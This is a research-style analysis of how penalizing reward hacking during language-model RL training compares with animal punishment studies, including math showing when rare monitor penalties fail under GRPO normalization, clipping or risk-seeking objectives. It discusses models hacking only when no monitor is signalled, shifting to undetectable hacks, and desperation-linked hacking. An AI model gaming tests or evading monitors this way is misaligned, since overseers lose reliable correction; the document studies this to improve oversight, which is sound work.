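| Group | With food | No food, phase 2 | No food, phase 3 | No food, phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shocks | Shocks | No shocks | No shocks |
| 2 | Shocks | No shocks | Shocks | No shocks |
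| 3 | No shocks | Shocks | No shocks | No shocks |

Only the third group had the same history as Estes's rats, with shocks beginning when the food stopped. The other two had received food and shocks together, so they had no reason at first to treat a shock as a sign of no food. Shahan and colleagues found some evidence that the shock acted as a signal in the third group. They attributed all the other changes in responding to how unpleasant the shock was when it began and the relief when it ended. The signal explanation therefore accounts for part of what Estes found, but rats can also change their behavior simply because an act has become more or less unpleasant.

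The psychologist Murray Sidman argued against using punishment partly because its effects are temporary. *Punishment and Its Putative Fallout* (Fontes and Shahan, 2020) later reappraised that argument. The recovery of punished behavior also encouraged the view that reward builds habits directly while punishment only suppresses them. Shahan and colleagues reject the claim that reward builds habits directly. An animal also stops pressing a lever when food stops, but people don't conclude from this that reward has no real effect.

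Recovery also occurs when food continues throughout. *Punishment Correlations in a Multiple Schedule* (Kling, 1970) describes an experiment by Azrin and colleagues in which pigeons received a shock for every nth peck. After the shocks ended, the pigeons returned to their old rate of pecking, suddenly if every peck had brought a shock and more gradually if only some had. This is probably because a bird that has received a shock for every peck can notice the change at its first safe peck, while a bird that has received one for every hundredth peck may need several hundred safe pecks to notice it.

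Punishment can still affect an animal after its behavior returns to the old rate. Kling describes a 1966 experiment in which Rachlin's pigeons pecked for food during two alternating periods, each marked by its own signal. In one period, a mild shock followed every peck. Pecking in that period fell, then recovered almost completely while the shocks continued. Rachlin then stopped the food in both periods but kept the shocks, and pecking died out faster in the punished period. When he stopped the shocks too, pecking in that period rose for a while and stayed above the rate in the other. The shocks had evidently still affected the birds when they were pecking at their normal rate. In a related experiment, Rachlin turned the shocks on repeatedly over a longer time, and the birds recovered less as the experiment continued, whereas habituation would have made them recover more.

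Recovery is not guaranteed. Solomon (1964) emphasized that the outcome of punishing a rewarded habit depends strongly on the punishment's intensity, and Estes noted that prolonged severe punishment could delay recovery indefinitely. An animal that has stopped pressing the lever entirely cannot learn that pressing has become safe.

An animal must keep learning to recover after punishment ends. It can learn from lever presses that are no longer punished, or its fear can fade while it waits in the box. A model with fixed weights does neither, and a model still in training can recover only if it sometimes produces the behavior that used to be penalized.

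### Places and signals

Punished behavior can also return simply because the animal has moved to a different place, which psychologists call renewal. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* (Marchant, Campbell and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for alcohol or cocaine in one chamber. The researchers then moved them to a chamber with different surroundings, where the drug was still available but some presses also brought a shock, and the rats pressed less. When the researchers later tested them in both chambers with neither drug nor shock, the rats pressed more in the first, where they had never been punished. Other experiments have found renewal with food, and it also occurs after extinction, rather than punishment, in a second chamber.

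In these studies, the rats seem to have learned that pressing brought shocks in the second chamber, rather than merely becoming afraid of the chamber. When Marchant and colleagues gave rats random shocks there, regardless of what they did, the rats drank as much alcohol as before. Two further experiments paired each punished rat with a partner that received the same shocks at the same times, and the partners kept working for food or cocaine as usual. Church's objection that paired designs tend to exaggerate the difference between the two rats applies to these two experiments. But exaggeration alone would not explain why the partners were entirely unaffected, and the experiment with random shocks did not use pairs.

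By contrast, Estes's rats pressed less even when the shocks did not depend on their pressing. Timing may explain part of the difference. Marchant and colleagues cite experiments in which rats first became afraid of the situation in general and learned which action caused the shock only later in the first session or in the next one.

Renewal requires an animal or model to tell contexts apart and behave differently in them. It does not require further learning, so a model with fixed weights could show it. If a monitor penalizes hacking on only one kind of problem, the model may learn to hack less on those problems but keep hacking on problems that look different.

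Animals can also use the punishment itself as a signal. *Discriminative properties of punishment* (Holz and Azrin, 1961) describes an experiment in which pigeons had two sessions a day. In one, pecking produced food at unpredictable times and every peck brought a shock. In the other, there was neither food nor shock. The shocks at first cut pecking by about half, but it recovered, and after three weeks the birds pecked more in the session with shocks than in the one without. Holz and Azrin then turned the shocks on for ten minutes in the middle of a session without food. The birds pecked faster while the shocks were on and slowed down when they stopped. Because the birds had received food only when they also received shocks, the shocks had come to signal that pecking might produce food.

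The reverse arrangement also worked. When shocks came only in the session without food, removing them made the birds peck more. Azrin and Holz later used this pattern to reinterpret Estes's results.

A strong shock can suppress behavior even when it signals reward. In a 1967 experiment by Murray and Nevin, which Kling also describes, pressing one bar turned on a light and, half the time, delivered a shock. With the light on, the animal had a chance to earn water at a second bar. In one condition water was available only after a shock, and in another only after no shock. A shock of 0.4 milliamperes raised pressing on the first bar above its earlier rate when it signaled water, and generally suppressed pressing when it signaled no water. A shock of 0.8 milliamperes suppressed pressing substantially in both conditions.

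Kling looked for a signal effect in rats and did not find one. A light indicated whether three presses or 33 would earn a pellet, and the rats almost never completed the 33. Three rats first received a mild shock for every press while the light was on, which was when they earned food. Kling then moved the shocks to the other period, expecting the rats to press more there because shocks had previously accompanied food, but they pressed even less. Kling's preferred explanation was that the rats could already tell from the light when food was available, so the shock was redundant as a signal.

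Results from three rats are too few to settle the matter, but the explanation suggests when punishment is likely to act as a signal. The animal must experience the shock before it decides whether to act again, and the shock must give it new information about future rewards. The coding task doesn't meet the first condition, because the penalty arrives after the response is complete and never appears in the text that the model reads. However, a sign in the prompt that a monitor is running could still serve the same role as Rachlin's signals, and the model could learn to hack only when that sign is missing.

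## Evidence on the role of fear and other emotions

A shock both hurts and frightens a rat, and a frightened rat does less of almost everything. If animals stop a punished act mainly because they are afraid, these experiments are a poor guide to reinforcement learning, where the penalty is only a number. More of the findings could carry over if animals stop because they have learned that the act leads to punishment, since an algorithm can use that information too.

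### Theories of how punishment works

According to Estes, punishment works through conditioned fear of whatever was present during the shock. That fear disrupts anything the animal is doing, even if the animal did not cause the shock.

Edwin Guthrie thought that punishment works by making the animal do something else. In an example that Church quotes, the effect of punishing a dog that is being taught to jump through a hoop depends on whether the trainer punishes it from the front or the rear. The punished act declines if the animal's reaction to the punishment interferes with the act, but punishment may strengthen the act if the reaction resembles it.

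O. H. Mowrer's two-process theory combines fear with learning from consequences. When a rat that has been shocked for pressing a lever starts to press it again, the sight and feel of its own movements frighten it because they have come before a shock. When it stops moving toward the lever, the fear subsides, and the relief rewards it for stopping. In *Punishment*, Solomon predicted from this theory that a very brief shock would teach the rat only fear, so pressing should return once the fear fades. If the shock lasts until the rat huddles in a corner, the rat also learns to huddle, and pressing should take longer to return because both the fear and the huddling must fade first.

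In the simplest and oldest theory, which Edward Thorndike proposed in 1913, an unpleasant outcome directly weakens the link between a situation and an act, just as a pleasant one strengthens it. Thorndike later dropped the claim about punishment after finding many cases in which punishment weakened an act little or not at all.

| Theory | Do shocks work as well if they come regardless of the act? | What happens to other behavior? |
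|---|---|---|
| Conditioned fear | Yes | It declines too, while the animal is afraid |
| Competing responses | Yes, if they provoke the same reaction | The competing reaction becomes common and stays common |
| Two-process theory | No | Something that interrupts the act increases |
| Direct weakening | No | The theory predicts no particular change |

Thorndike's discarded theory is the one that most resembles a policy gradient.

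### Shocks that depend on the act

Estes found that shocks reduced lever-pressing by roughly the same amount whether or not pressing caused them. Later researchers found differences. In one experiment that Church describes, Hunt and Brady gave some rats a shock for every press during a three-minute signal, and gave other rats two shocks as the signal ended, whatever they did. Both groups almost stopped pressing during the signal. The rats that could not control the shocks crouched, froze and defecated, and they also pressed less in sessions without the signal. The punished rats repeatedly began to press the lever and then stopped.

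Fear and learned avoidance can both reduce lever pressing, so a count of presses can hide the difference between them, especially with strong shocks. Weaker shocks separate the two better. Annau and Kamin found that a signal paired with a 0.28-milliampere shock did not frighten animals enough to disrupt pressing, but the same shock reduced pressing when it was used as punishment. In a 1950 experiment by Lichtenstein, ten dogs received a shock when they began to eat. They stopped eating after an average of 1.7 shocks and refused food in the apparatus for the next three days of testing. Three other dogs received the shock when the food appeared, before they ate, and they continued to eat.

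Church concluded that fear can suppress behavior by itself but that shocks suppress an act more when they depend on it, so conditioned fear can't be the whole explanation. But shocks that depend on an act don't always suppress it. *Shocking action* (Eder et al., 2017) found that people began an action faster when it produced a shock, though not when the shock was strong. A harmless vibration had the same effect, so people may simply have taken the shock as a sign that their action had worked. In the gradient update, by contrast, a penalty always lowers the score of the response it follows.

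### What animals do instead

Dunham (1971), in *Punishment*, objected that psychologists had rarely tested theories about competing behavior. When an animal stopped doing the punished act, they had inferred that it must be doing something else. Dunham's laboratory therefore put nine gerbils, one at a time, into a chamber with food, water and a roll of paper to shred, and an observer timed each activity. Three gerbils then received mild shocks for eating, three for drinking and three for shredding.

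The shocks made the gerbils bite the metal bars of the floor. According to the competing-response theory, biting should have become a habit and displaced the punished activity. Biting mostly faded in the gerbils punished for eating, and shredding increased. Biting did increase in those punished for shredding. Of the three gerbils punished for drinking, two shredded more and one bit the bars more.

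In every gerbil, the punished activity fell quickly, while the activity that replaced it rose slowly after an initial disruption, so the replacement can hardly have caused the decline. This timing is also evidence against two-process theory, but weaker evidence, because the theory's defenders can always propose a reaction that nobody observed. Dunham quotes Schuster and Rachlin's complaint that all the critical events in the theory happen inside the animal, so experimenters cannot disprove it.

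Dunham suggested that animals reduce whatever activity best predicts a shock and increase whatever best predicts safety. An algorithm could follow that rule without any emotion.

### Fear without avoidance

A more direct approach is to measure fear and avoidance in the same animal. In *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues trained 48 rats to press two levers for food. Pressing one lever occasionally turned on a ten-second tone or flashing light that ended in a shock, while pressing the other turned on a different cue that ended without one. The researchers measured avoidance by how much less a rat pressed the punished lever between cues, and fear by how much less it pressed both levers during the warning cue.

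After six daily sessions, an automatic procedure sorted the rats by their behavior into 15 that were sensitive to punishment and 33 that were not. As expected from this sorting, the sensitive rats had cut back much more on the punished lever (F(1,46) = 105.96, p < 0.001). But the warning cue suppressed pressing about equally in both groups (F(1,46) = 1.01, p = 0.32). Both groups had also pressed equally fast before the shocks began, so a stronger appetite for food does not explain the insensitivity.

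The insensitive rats pressed both levers slightly less than before, much like animals that receive shocks whatever they do. The researchers concluded that these rats were afraid but had not learned that their own presses caused the shocks. However, the researchers could not rule out that the rats had learned this and were unable to stop themselves from pressing. The schedule may explain why so many rats were insensitive, because the lever produced the warning cue only about once a minute, which gave the rats little evidence that their presses mattered.

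*Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in 135 students who played the game with planets and pirates. By the last round, 43 players strongly preferred the safe planet and the other 92 did not. The two groups disliked the attacks about equally (F(1,133) = 0.04, p = 0.83), and both knew which ship carried them out. The 92 players valued rewards slightly less than the others did, so a stronger desire for reward does not explain their choices either.

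The insensitive players did not know which planet brought the attacking ship. Beliefs about this accounted for 37 percent of the variation in how much players avoided the punished planet. Using those beliefs alone, a statistical model classified players into the correct group 85 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent if every player were labeled insensitive. Questionnaires on anxiety, impulsivity and sensitivity to threat did not distinguish the groups. Players reported their beliefs between rounds, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit their behavior. Still, the later experiment with matched average losses fits the same explanation.

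Both studies only compare individuals who happened to differ. *Medial Orbitofrontal Cortex Regulates Instrumental Conditioned Punishment, but not Pavlovian Conditioned Fear* (Ma, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues, 2020) instead tested the effect of destroying part of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in 14 rats. Seven control rats had the same surgery without the damage. On the same two-lever task, the controls learned to avoid the punished lever (F(1,19) = 11.79, p = 0.003) and the damaged rats did not (F < 1). The difference between the groups was narrowly significant (p = 0.037). Both groups feared the warning cue equally.

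For the next five days, Ma and colleagues delivered cues, shocks and food twice as often, and the damaged rats then learned to avoid the punished lever too. The extra days of practice may have helped as much as the higher frequency. In a second experiment, 14 rats received the same damage after they had learned to avoid the punished lever, and 11 had surgery without the damage. In a 20-minute test with food but no shocks, both groups avoided the punished lever at first. By the last five minutes, the damaged rats were pressing the two levers equally, while the controls still avoided the punished one. The region therefore seems to help rats learn what an action leads to and keep using that knowledge without reminders.

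These experiments show that fear of a punishment is not enough to make an animal stop causing it, but they leave open whether fear is necessary. Every rat found the shock unpleasant, and the researchers measured fear of a tone or a light, whereas two-process theory concerns fear of the sensations of pressing. A rat that has not linked its presses to the shock would have no reason to fear pressing. Whether or not fear is necessary, the animal first has to learn which act causes the shock. Policy-gradient training provides part of this information automatically, because the trainer attaches each penalty to the response that the monitor flagged.

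### Claims about side effects

Sidman argued against punishment partly because of its emotional side effects. He said punished animals and people might try to escape, become aggressive, or try to control whoever was punishing them. Fontes and Shahan found these concerns reasonable but saw no strong evidence that the effects are universal, long-lasting or specific to punishment.

General suppression does occur, often early and briefly. In the 2019 experiment, four female rats, grouped together in a finer sorting, at first pressed both levers much less. By the last two sessions, they pressed the safe lever at its original rate and avoided the punished one more than any other group. Dunham's gerbils also cut back on several activities when the shocks began.

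Much of the evidence on aggression comes from shocks that animals could not prevent. Dunham describes an experiment by Powell and Creer in which pairs of rats received 100 such shocks per session and attacked each other more and more over ten days. The rats were maturing during this time, which could have made them more aggressive. Dunham also suggested that they had learned to associate fighting with safety, because an attack usually came just after a shock, when the next one was furthest away. When an animal's own act brings on the shocks, it can prevent them by stopping, and its emotional reactions generally disappear within a few sessions.

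Some effects of punishment have been severe. Masserman frightened monkeys with a toy snake while they ate, and they developed tics, cried for long periods and refused food. Solomon contrasted them with rats that receive food for a correct turn in a maze and a shock for a wrong one. Those rats are upset at first but soon run eagerly. Solomon guessed that lasting disturbance is more likely when the punished behavior is instinctive, such as eating, and the animal has no signal for when eating is safe. Another rewarded way to reach the goal might also protect the animal. An honest solution is such an alternative in the coding task, at least on problems the model can solve.

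Another possible side effect of punishment, according to *A Discussion of Positive Behavior Support and Applied Behavior Analysis*, is that the punisher is rewarded when the unwanted behavior stops. A developer who sees flagged hacks decline has a similar reason to keep relying on the monitor, even if the model has only switched to hacks that the monitor misses.

### How a penalty could spread without fear

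Standard training has no counterpart to fear, although a developer could add a variable that rises after penalties and dampens all behavior, like the one in some simulated learners. A model also can't stop responding altogether, as a frightened rat can, because it always writes something. GRPO further limits how general the suppression can be. The advantages within a group of responses add up to zero, so an update that pushes some responses down also pushes others up.

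A penalty can still affect behavior that nobody penalized, because the same weights produce all of a model's responses. Suppose the trainer updates on response y to problem x, with advantage A and a small step size η. The probability of another response y′ to another problem x′ then changes by approximately

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η A [∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′)]

The product in square brackets measures how much the two responses depend on the same weights in the same direction. If the product is positive, a penalty that makes A negative makes both responses less likely. If it is zero, the penalty doesn't affect the second response, and if it is negative, the penalty makes the second response more likely.

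Suppose a model's tendency to use a shortcut is w + u₁ on one problem and w + u₂ on another, where w is a weight that both problems share. A penalty on the first problem lowers w and u₁ equally, say by 0.1 each. The tendency then falls by 0.2 on the first problem and by 0.1 on the second, where the model was never penalized. The drop on the second problem is desirable if the behavior there is also a hack, but if that behavior is harmless, such as writing a legitimate test function, the drop resembles the general suppression seen in frightened animals.

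The effects of punishment should spread differently through fear than through gradient updates. Fear affects most of what an animal does in a place or during a signal that it associates with shock. A gradient update affects responses that the network produces in a similar way to the penalized one, and these could come up in quite different tasks. A developer could measure the spread by tracking a harmless behavior that the monitor never flags, which would serve the same purpose as the second lever in the rat experiments.

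How far a penalty spreads in a large model depends on what the model's representations have in common. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to taking illegitimate shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator and expecting an automated check. For each concept, it used 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding to find the direction, which then correctly sorted all 20 pairs held back for testing. It also tracked these directions as the model learned to hack. If a model represents shortcuts in this general way, a penalty for one shortcut could spread to others through the shared representation, but the sorting result does not show that training updates change behavior by that route.

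### Emotion-like representations in language models

Although the update involves no emotion, the model it trains may represent emotions internally. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found patterns of activation in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to particular emotion concepts. Anthropic's summary of the paper, published under the same title (2026), suggests that such representations could come from training models to act like a character with human-like traits.

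One of these patterns, for desperation, affected reward hacking. When the model repeatedly failed a coding task, the pattern grew stronger in the steps before the model took a shortcut to pass the tests. Sofroniew and colleagues then changed the pattern's strength while the model worked, a method called steering. As they increased it, the rate of hacking rose from about 5 percent to about 70 percent. Because they changed the pattern directly, the result is evidence that it influences hacking and does not merely accompany it.

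The hacking may be better explained by a model's representation of a task going badly than by desperation. *Breaking Bad* (2026), which distinguishes the two, steered this representation in models given impossible tasks. The steering raised or lowered the rate of hacking strongly compared with steering other patterns. Moderate steering mainly changed how long a model kept trying honest fixes, and had less effect on whether it thought the task was possible. When the pattern was turned down, models that didn't hack kept submitting honest fixes until they reached the limit. Turning it up made the model write more about frustration and failure. Stronger steering began to impair the model.

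Both experiments changed a model's activations while it worked on a task, so neither tested a training penalty. A penalty changes the weights after the response is complete, so it cannot alarm the model in the way a shock alarms a rat. A failed test in the middle of a task is a closer parallel, because the model reads the result and then decides what to do next. Even then the effect differs, because the desperation pattern made the model hack more, whereas fear made the rats in the lever experiments press less.

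The Luo Lab at Stanford, commenting on the work by Sofroniew and colleagues, called it debatable whether such computations can teach us about those in biological brains. The same caution applies to using fear in rats to predict what happens inside a model. A penalty could still alter these patterns indirectly, by changing how strongly they arise when a task goes badly or how readily they lead to a hack. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model with and without the penalty, steering the same patterns in each copy, and comparing how much the hacking changes.

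## Mathematical analysis: detection probability against penalty size

For the simplest learner, a rare, heavy penalty works exactly as well as a frequent, light one with the same average, as one might expect if fear plays no part in the update. The equivalence can fail when the learner sees few examples, when the algorithm rescales or clips rewards, or when the developer trains for something other than the average reward.

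### When only the average penalty matters

Take a policy with two actions, working honestly and misbehaving. A single weight θ sets the probability m of misbehaving, with m = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Honest work earns R on average. Misbehavior earns R + g if the monitor misses it and R + g − C if the monitor flags it, which happens at random with probability p. The expected return is

J(θ) = (1 − m)R + m(R + g − pC) = R + m(g − pC)

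The derivative of m with respect to θ is m(1 − m), so the expected gradient is

dJ/dθ = m(1 − m)(g − pC)

The factor m(1 − m) is always positive, so misbehavior becomes rarer whenever pC exceeds g. The detection probability and the penalty appear only as a product. Subtracting a group's average reward does not change this result. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that subtracting the average gives the same update as an unbiased baseline computed from the other responses, multiplied by a constant slightly below one.

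Suppose one monitor catches 40 percent of misbehavior and subtracts 5 from the reward each time, while another catches 5 percent and subtracts 40. The average penalty per act of misbehavior is 2 in both cases, so when g = 1 the expected gradient is −m(1 − m) under either monitor.

Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that a punishment must grow as it becomes less certain. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders applies this idea to an AI that writes an essay using a library too large for its overseer to search. The overseer checks the essay against a few books picked at random. If it finds copying, it subtracts a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of having picked the right books. Copying then has a negative expected reward, however small that chance is. The overseer needs only a lower bound on the chance, because underestimating it just makes the penalty larger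 than necessary.

If the monitor also falsely flags a share f of honest responses, the gradient depends on g − (p − f)C. Wong and colleagues compare expected rewards under a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time and errs at random. A hack has an expected reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, and their results with random-error monitors fit such expected values. By the same formula, a hack on their coding task has a lower expected reward than an honest attempt once the monitor's accuracy exceeds about 83 percent.

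A heavier penalty also increases the harm from each false alarm. If both monitors in the example above wrongly flag 2 percent of honest responses, honest responses lose an average of 0.1 when C is 5 and 0.8 when C is 40. The average reward for misbehavior is then 0.9 lower than for honest work under the first monitor, but only 0.2 lower under the second. A developer who makes up for a low p with a high C therefore needs a monitor with fewer false alarms.

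The equivalence also requires that the monitor miss hacks at random. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes settings where a monitor never flags some kinds of hack, and where penalizing the other kinds led models to use the undetectable ones at a high rate. For those hacks p is zero, so they go unpenalized however large the penalty is.

### Too few examples of the penalty

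Each update uses only one batch, which may contain few detections or none. If a batch contains eight misbehaving responses, the chance that the monitor detects none of them is 0.6⁸, or 1.7 percent, when the detection probability p is 0.4, and 0.95⁸, or 66 percent, when p is 0.05. An update with no detections makes misbehavior more likely, just as it would if there were no monitor.

The penalty on one misbehaving response has a variance of C²p(1 − p), which is 6 for the frequent penalty and 76 for the rare one. A commenter in *Improbable oversight an attempt at informed oversight*, the forum discussion of Saunders's proposal, pointed out that an agent needs roughly Var(R)/ε² examples of an action to estimate its average reward to within ε. If ε is 0.5, half the true disadvantage of misbehaving, the agent needs about 24 examples in the first case and 304 in the second.

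The discussion also covered the extreme case, in which the overseer picks the right books less than once in a billion tries. No penalty will then ever appear in training, and the agent will turn out exactly as if there were none. One reply was that an agent intelligent enough to understand how its reward is computed could work out the expected value without ever being penalized. The commenter objected that reinforcement learning gives an agent its goals only through the rewards it receives, so the penalties have to appear at some point.

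Another suggestion was to train on made-up examples of plagiarism with the penalty attached. This would supply the missing detections, but the agent might learn to avoid only the methods in the examples. This limitation matters most for misbehavior the developer did not think of.

A policy-gradient learner makes a small change after every batch without needing to estimate the average payoff first, and the errors of many small changes tend to cancel. With g at 1 and C at 40, each miss favors misbehavior by 1 and each detection counts against it by 39. There are 19 misses for every detection on average, so detections outweigh misses by about two to one. Errors have less chance to cancel when training is short, the steps are large or the model seldom misbehaves, so rare detection matters most in those cases.

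The coding task uses batches of 256 responses. If 1 percent of them are hacks, a monitor with p = 0.4 catches about one hack per update, while a monitor with p = 0.05 catches about one every eight updates. Over 400 updates, the first catches about 410 hacks and the second about 51. If hacking spreads, detections also become more frequent, so a run that misses early hacks by chance can still recover.

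This correction weakens when nearly every response is a hack. The factor m(1 − m) is about 25 times smaller at m = 99 percent than at 50 percent. Trainers that compare responses to the same problem also need groups that contain both hacks and non-hacks. When 99 percent of responses are hacks, only about 15 percent of groups of 16 contain both. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when mixed groups are rare, the whole learning signal comes from a few of them, which makes the updates very noisy.

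### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the mean reward of a group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Dividing by the standard deviation makes updates from different problems more similar in size. It also shrinks a heavy penalty, because the penalty itself increases the standard deviation.

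An example calculated from the formula, not taken from an experiment, shows how much this can matter. In a group of 16 responses, eight are honest and earn 1 each. The other eight misbehave and earn 2 each, minus C if the monitor catches them. The net push on misbehavior is the sum of the advantages of the eight misbehaving responses. In the two-action policy, this sum divided by 16 is exactly the change in θ before the step size is applied.

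If the monitor catches none of them, the standard deviation is 0.5. Each misbehaving response then has an advantage of +1, and the net push is +8. If it catches k of them and C is very large, the difference between 1 and 2 hardly matters any more. Each caught response has an advantage of −√((16 − k)/k), and each of the others, honest or not, has +√(k/(16 − k)). Adding up the eight misbehaving responses gives

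net push = −8√(k/(16 − k))

The table compares this limit with the two penalties used above.

| Caught, out of 8 | C = 5 | C = 40 | C very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +8.0 | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| 1 | +1.3 | −1.7 | −2.1 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −2.8 | −3.0 |
| 4 | −3.1 | −4.5 | −4.6 |
| 8 | −8.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 |

Even when the penalty is enormous, a group with one detection pushes against misbehavior only about a quarter as hard as a group with no detections pushes toward it. The frequent, light penalty and the rare, heavy one have the same average. But averaged over the possible numbers of detections, the net push is −2.0 for the light penalty, which suppresses misbehavior, and +4.7 for the heavy one, which lets it grow. An update that only subtracts the mean gives a net push of −4 in both cases.

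With this mix of responses, no penalty can deter misbehavior if p is below about 0.16. Increasing C always brings the push closer to the limit in the last column, but never past it. Making misbehavior less profitable doesn't help either, because a group with no detections gives +8 for any positive g.

The threshold depends on how many responses in the group misbehave:

| Misbehaving responses, out of 16 | Lowest p at which any penalty can deter |
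|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 0.14 |

The required detection probability is highest when misbehavior is new. If one response misbehaves and the other 15 in its group are honest and identical, its advantage is +√15 when the monitor misses it and −√15 when the monitor catches it, for any penalty C larger than the gain g. The monitor therefore has to catch it more than half the time for its average advantage to be negative.

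This result is weaker when honest responses differ in quality, as they usually do. In a coding-task group with five correct programs, ten wrong ones and one hack, a missed hack gets a smaller advantage than before because the correct programs score just as well. The monitor now has to catch the hack about 66 percent of the time if C is 3.0 and 37 percent if C is 6.0. Even with an unlimited penalty, it has to catch the hack 25 percent of the time.

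*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version of this limit. In a group of G responses, the advantage from one extreme reward is at most √(G − 1) in size, while the differences among the other responses' advantages shrink toward zero as that reward becomes more extreme. An extreme penalty can therefore interfere with learning the task. If C is 40 and the monitor catches the hack in the coding group above, the wrong programs get a positive advantage of 0.15 and the correct ones get 0.47. The gap between them is about a sixth of what it would be if the monitor had missed the hack.

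Experiments on a different problem support the explanation. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and gave them a higher reward the more probability they had assigned to the actual outcome. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, GRPO led the model to state the lowest or highest probability available, regardless of the true probability. Without the division by the standard deviation, the model's probabilities were accurate. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments, the average gap between stated and actual probabilities was 29 percentage points with the division and about 4 without it.

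An overconfident forecast usually earns a little extra and occasionally loses a lot, much like misbehavior under a rare, heavy penalty. Bereket and Leskovec found that groups with large losses also had larger standard deviations, so dividing by the standard deviation reduced the weight of those losses. The division distorts rare losses in both cases, although in their experiments one outcome applied to the whole group, while a monitor flags each response separately.

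A developer can avoid the distortion by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes for other reasons. The paper also recommends that trainers stop dividing each response's update by its length, because doing so weakens the penalty on each fragment of a long response. Larger groups also help. With 64 responses, half of them misbehaving, the threshold falls from 0.16 to about 0.06. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, another common practice, has a similar effect because a large batch is less likely to contain no detections.

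### Clipping

Some algorithms limit the size of rewards before learning from them. The best-known is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games with every reward clipped to between −1 and +1. Scores differ greatly from game to game, and clipping let the same training settings work for all of them. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) found that without clipping or another correction, typical update sizes differed between games by a factor of more than a million.

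Clipping also changes what the program learns to do. According to *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), when all rewards are larger than one, a program trained with clipping learns to collect rewards as often as possible, regardless of their size. In one game, the program trained with clipping shot at anything that moved and ignored the mothership.

Clipping shrinks large penalties in the same way. Suppose the trainer clips all scores to between −5 and +5. Under the light penalty, a caught response scores −3, which clipping doesn't change. Under the heavy penalty, a score of −38 becomes −5, so the effective penalty is 7 instead of 40. The average penalty for misbehavior is then 0.35, well below the gain of 1, so misbehavior raises the average score.

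PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, clips the update instead of the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that once an update has made a penalized action less likely by a set proportion, often 10 to 30 percent, reducing its probability further brings no more gain from that sample. A heavier penalty might reach this limit sooner but add little after that. The limit doesn't affect the first update after the model writes its responses, so it matters only when the trainer uses the same batch several times.

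Bereket and Leskovec tested whether this kind of clipping biases learning from random outcomes. In their simulation, they made ten updates from each batch, with limits as tight as 0.1 percent. The probabilities stayed accurate as long as they left out the division by the standard deviation. Reward clipping is therefore more likely than this kind of clipping to weaken a rare, heavy penalty.

### Objectives that are not the average

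A developer can also choose an objective that gives extra weight to very good or very bad outcomes. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use

J = (1/β) log E[e^(βr)]

where r is the reward and E is the average over the model's responses. As β approaches zero, J becomes the ordinary average. A positive β gives more weight to the highest rewards, which makes the learner risk-seeking, and a negative β gives more weight to the lowest, which makes it risk-averse.

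The table applies this formula to the two penalties and shows how much the choice between them matters. Each entry gives the value of misbehaving compared with honest work, so a negative number means the penalty deters.

| Objective | p = 0.4, C = 5 | p = 0.05, C = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, β = −0.1 | −1.3 | −12.0 |
| Average, β near 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Risk-seeking, β = 0.1 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

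Even mild risk-seeking makes the rare penalty ineffective. If β is 1, no penalty, however large, deters misbehavior unless the monitor catches at least 63 percent of it. This is because the advantage that Jiang and colleagues derive can never be lower than −1/β.

The risk-seeking objective is meant to make language models explore. In a test with 100 possible actions, an ordinary learner that started near an action worth 0.6 stayed there, while risk-seeking learners with β of 4 or more found the best action, worth 1.0. The objective gives a few high rewards more weight than many penalties, so it would also favor a hack that occasionally evades the monitor.

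Risk-averse training has the opposite effect, making the severity of a penalty matter more than its certainty. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one version, which optimizes the average reward of the worst share of responses. In the example, the worst 5 percent of misbehaving responses all incur the penalty in both cases. They score 39 below honest work under the rare, severe penalty and 4 below it under the frequent, mild one.

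### When the number of audits is fixed

The calculations so far assume that p stays the same however often the agent misbehaves. On an interval schedule it does not. Suppose that audits become due at random, at an average rate of λ per minute, and that each one punishes the next act of misbehavior. An agent that misbehaves at a rate of m per minute waits 1/λ minutes on average for an audit to become due, and then 1/m minutes until it next misbehaves. The rate of punishment is therefore

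1/(1/λ + 1/m) = λm/(λ + m)

Baum (2025), in *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules with a Molar View of Behavior*, uses the same formula for food on interval schedules. The curve is steep when the animal responds slowly and nearly flat when it responds fast. If g is the gain from each act, the agent's payoff per minute is

U(m) = gm − Cλm/(λ + m)

The second derivative of the payoff, 2Cλ²/(λ + m)³, is positive, so the payoff curve bends upward and its highest point is at one end. The agent therefore does best either by not misbehaving at all or by misbehaving as fast as it can.

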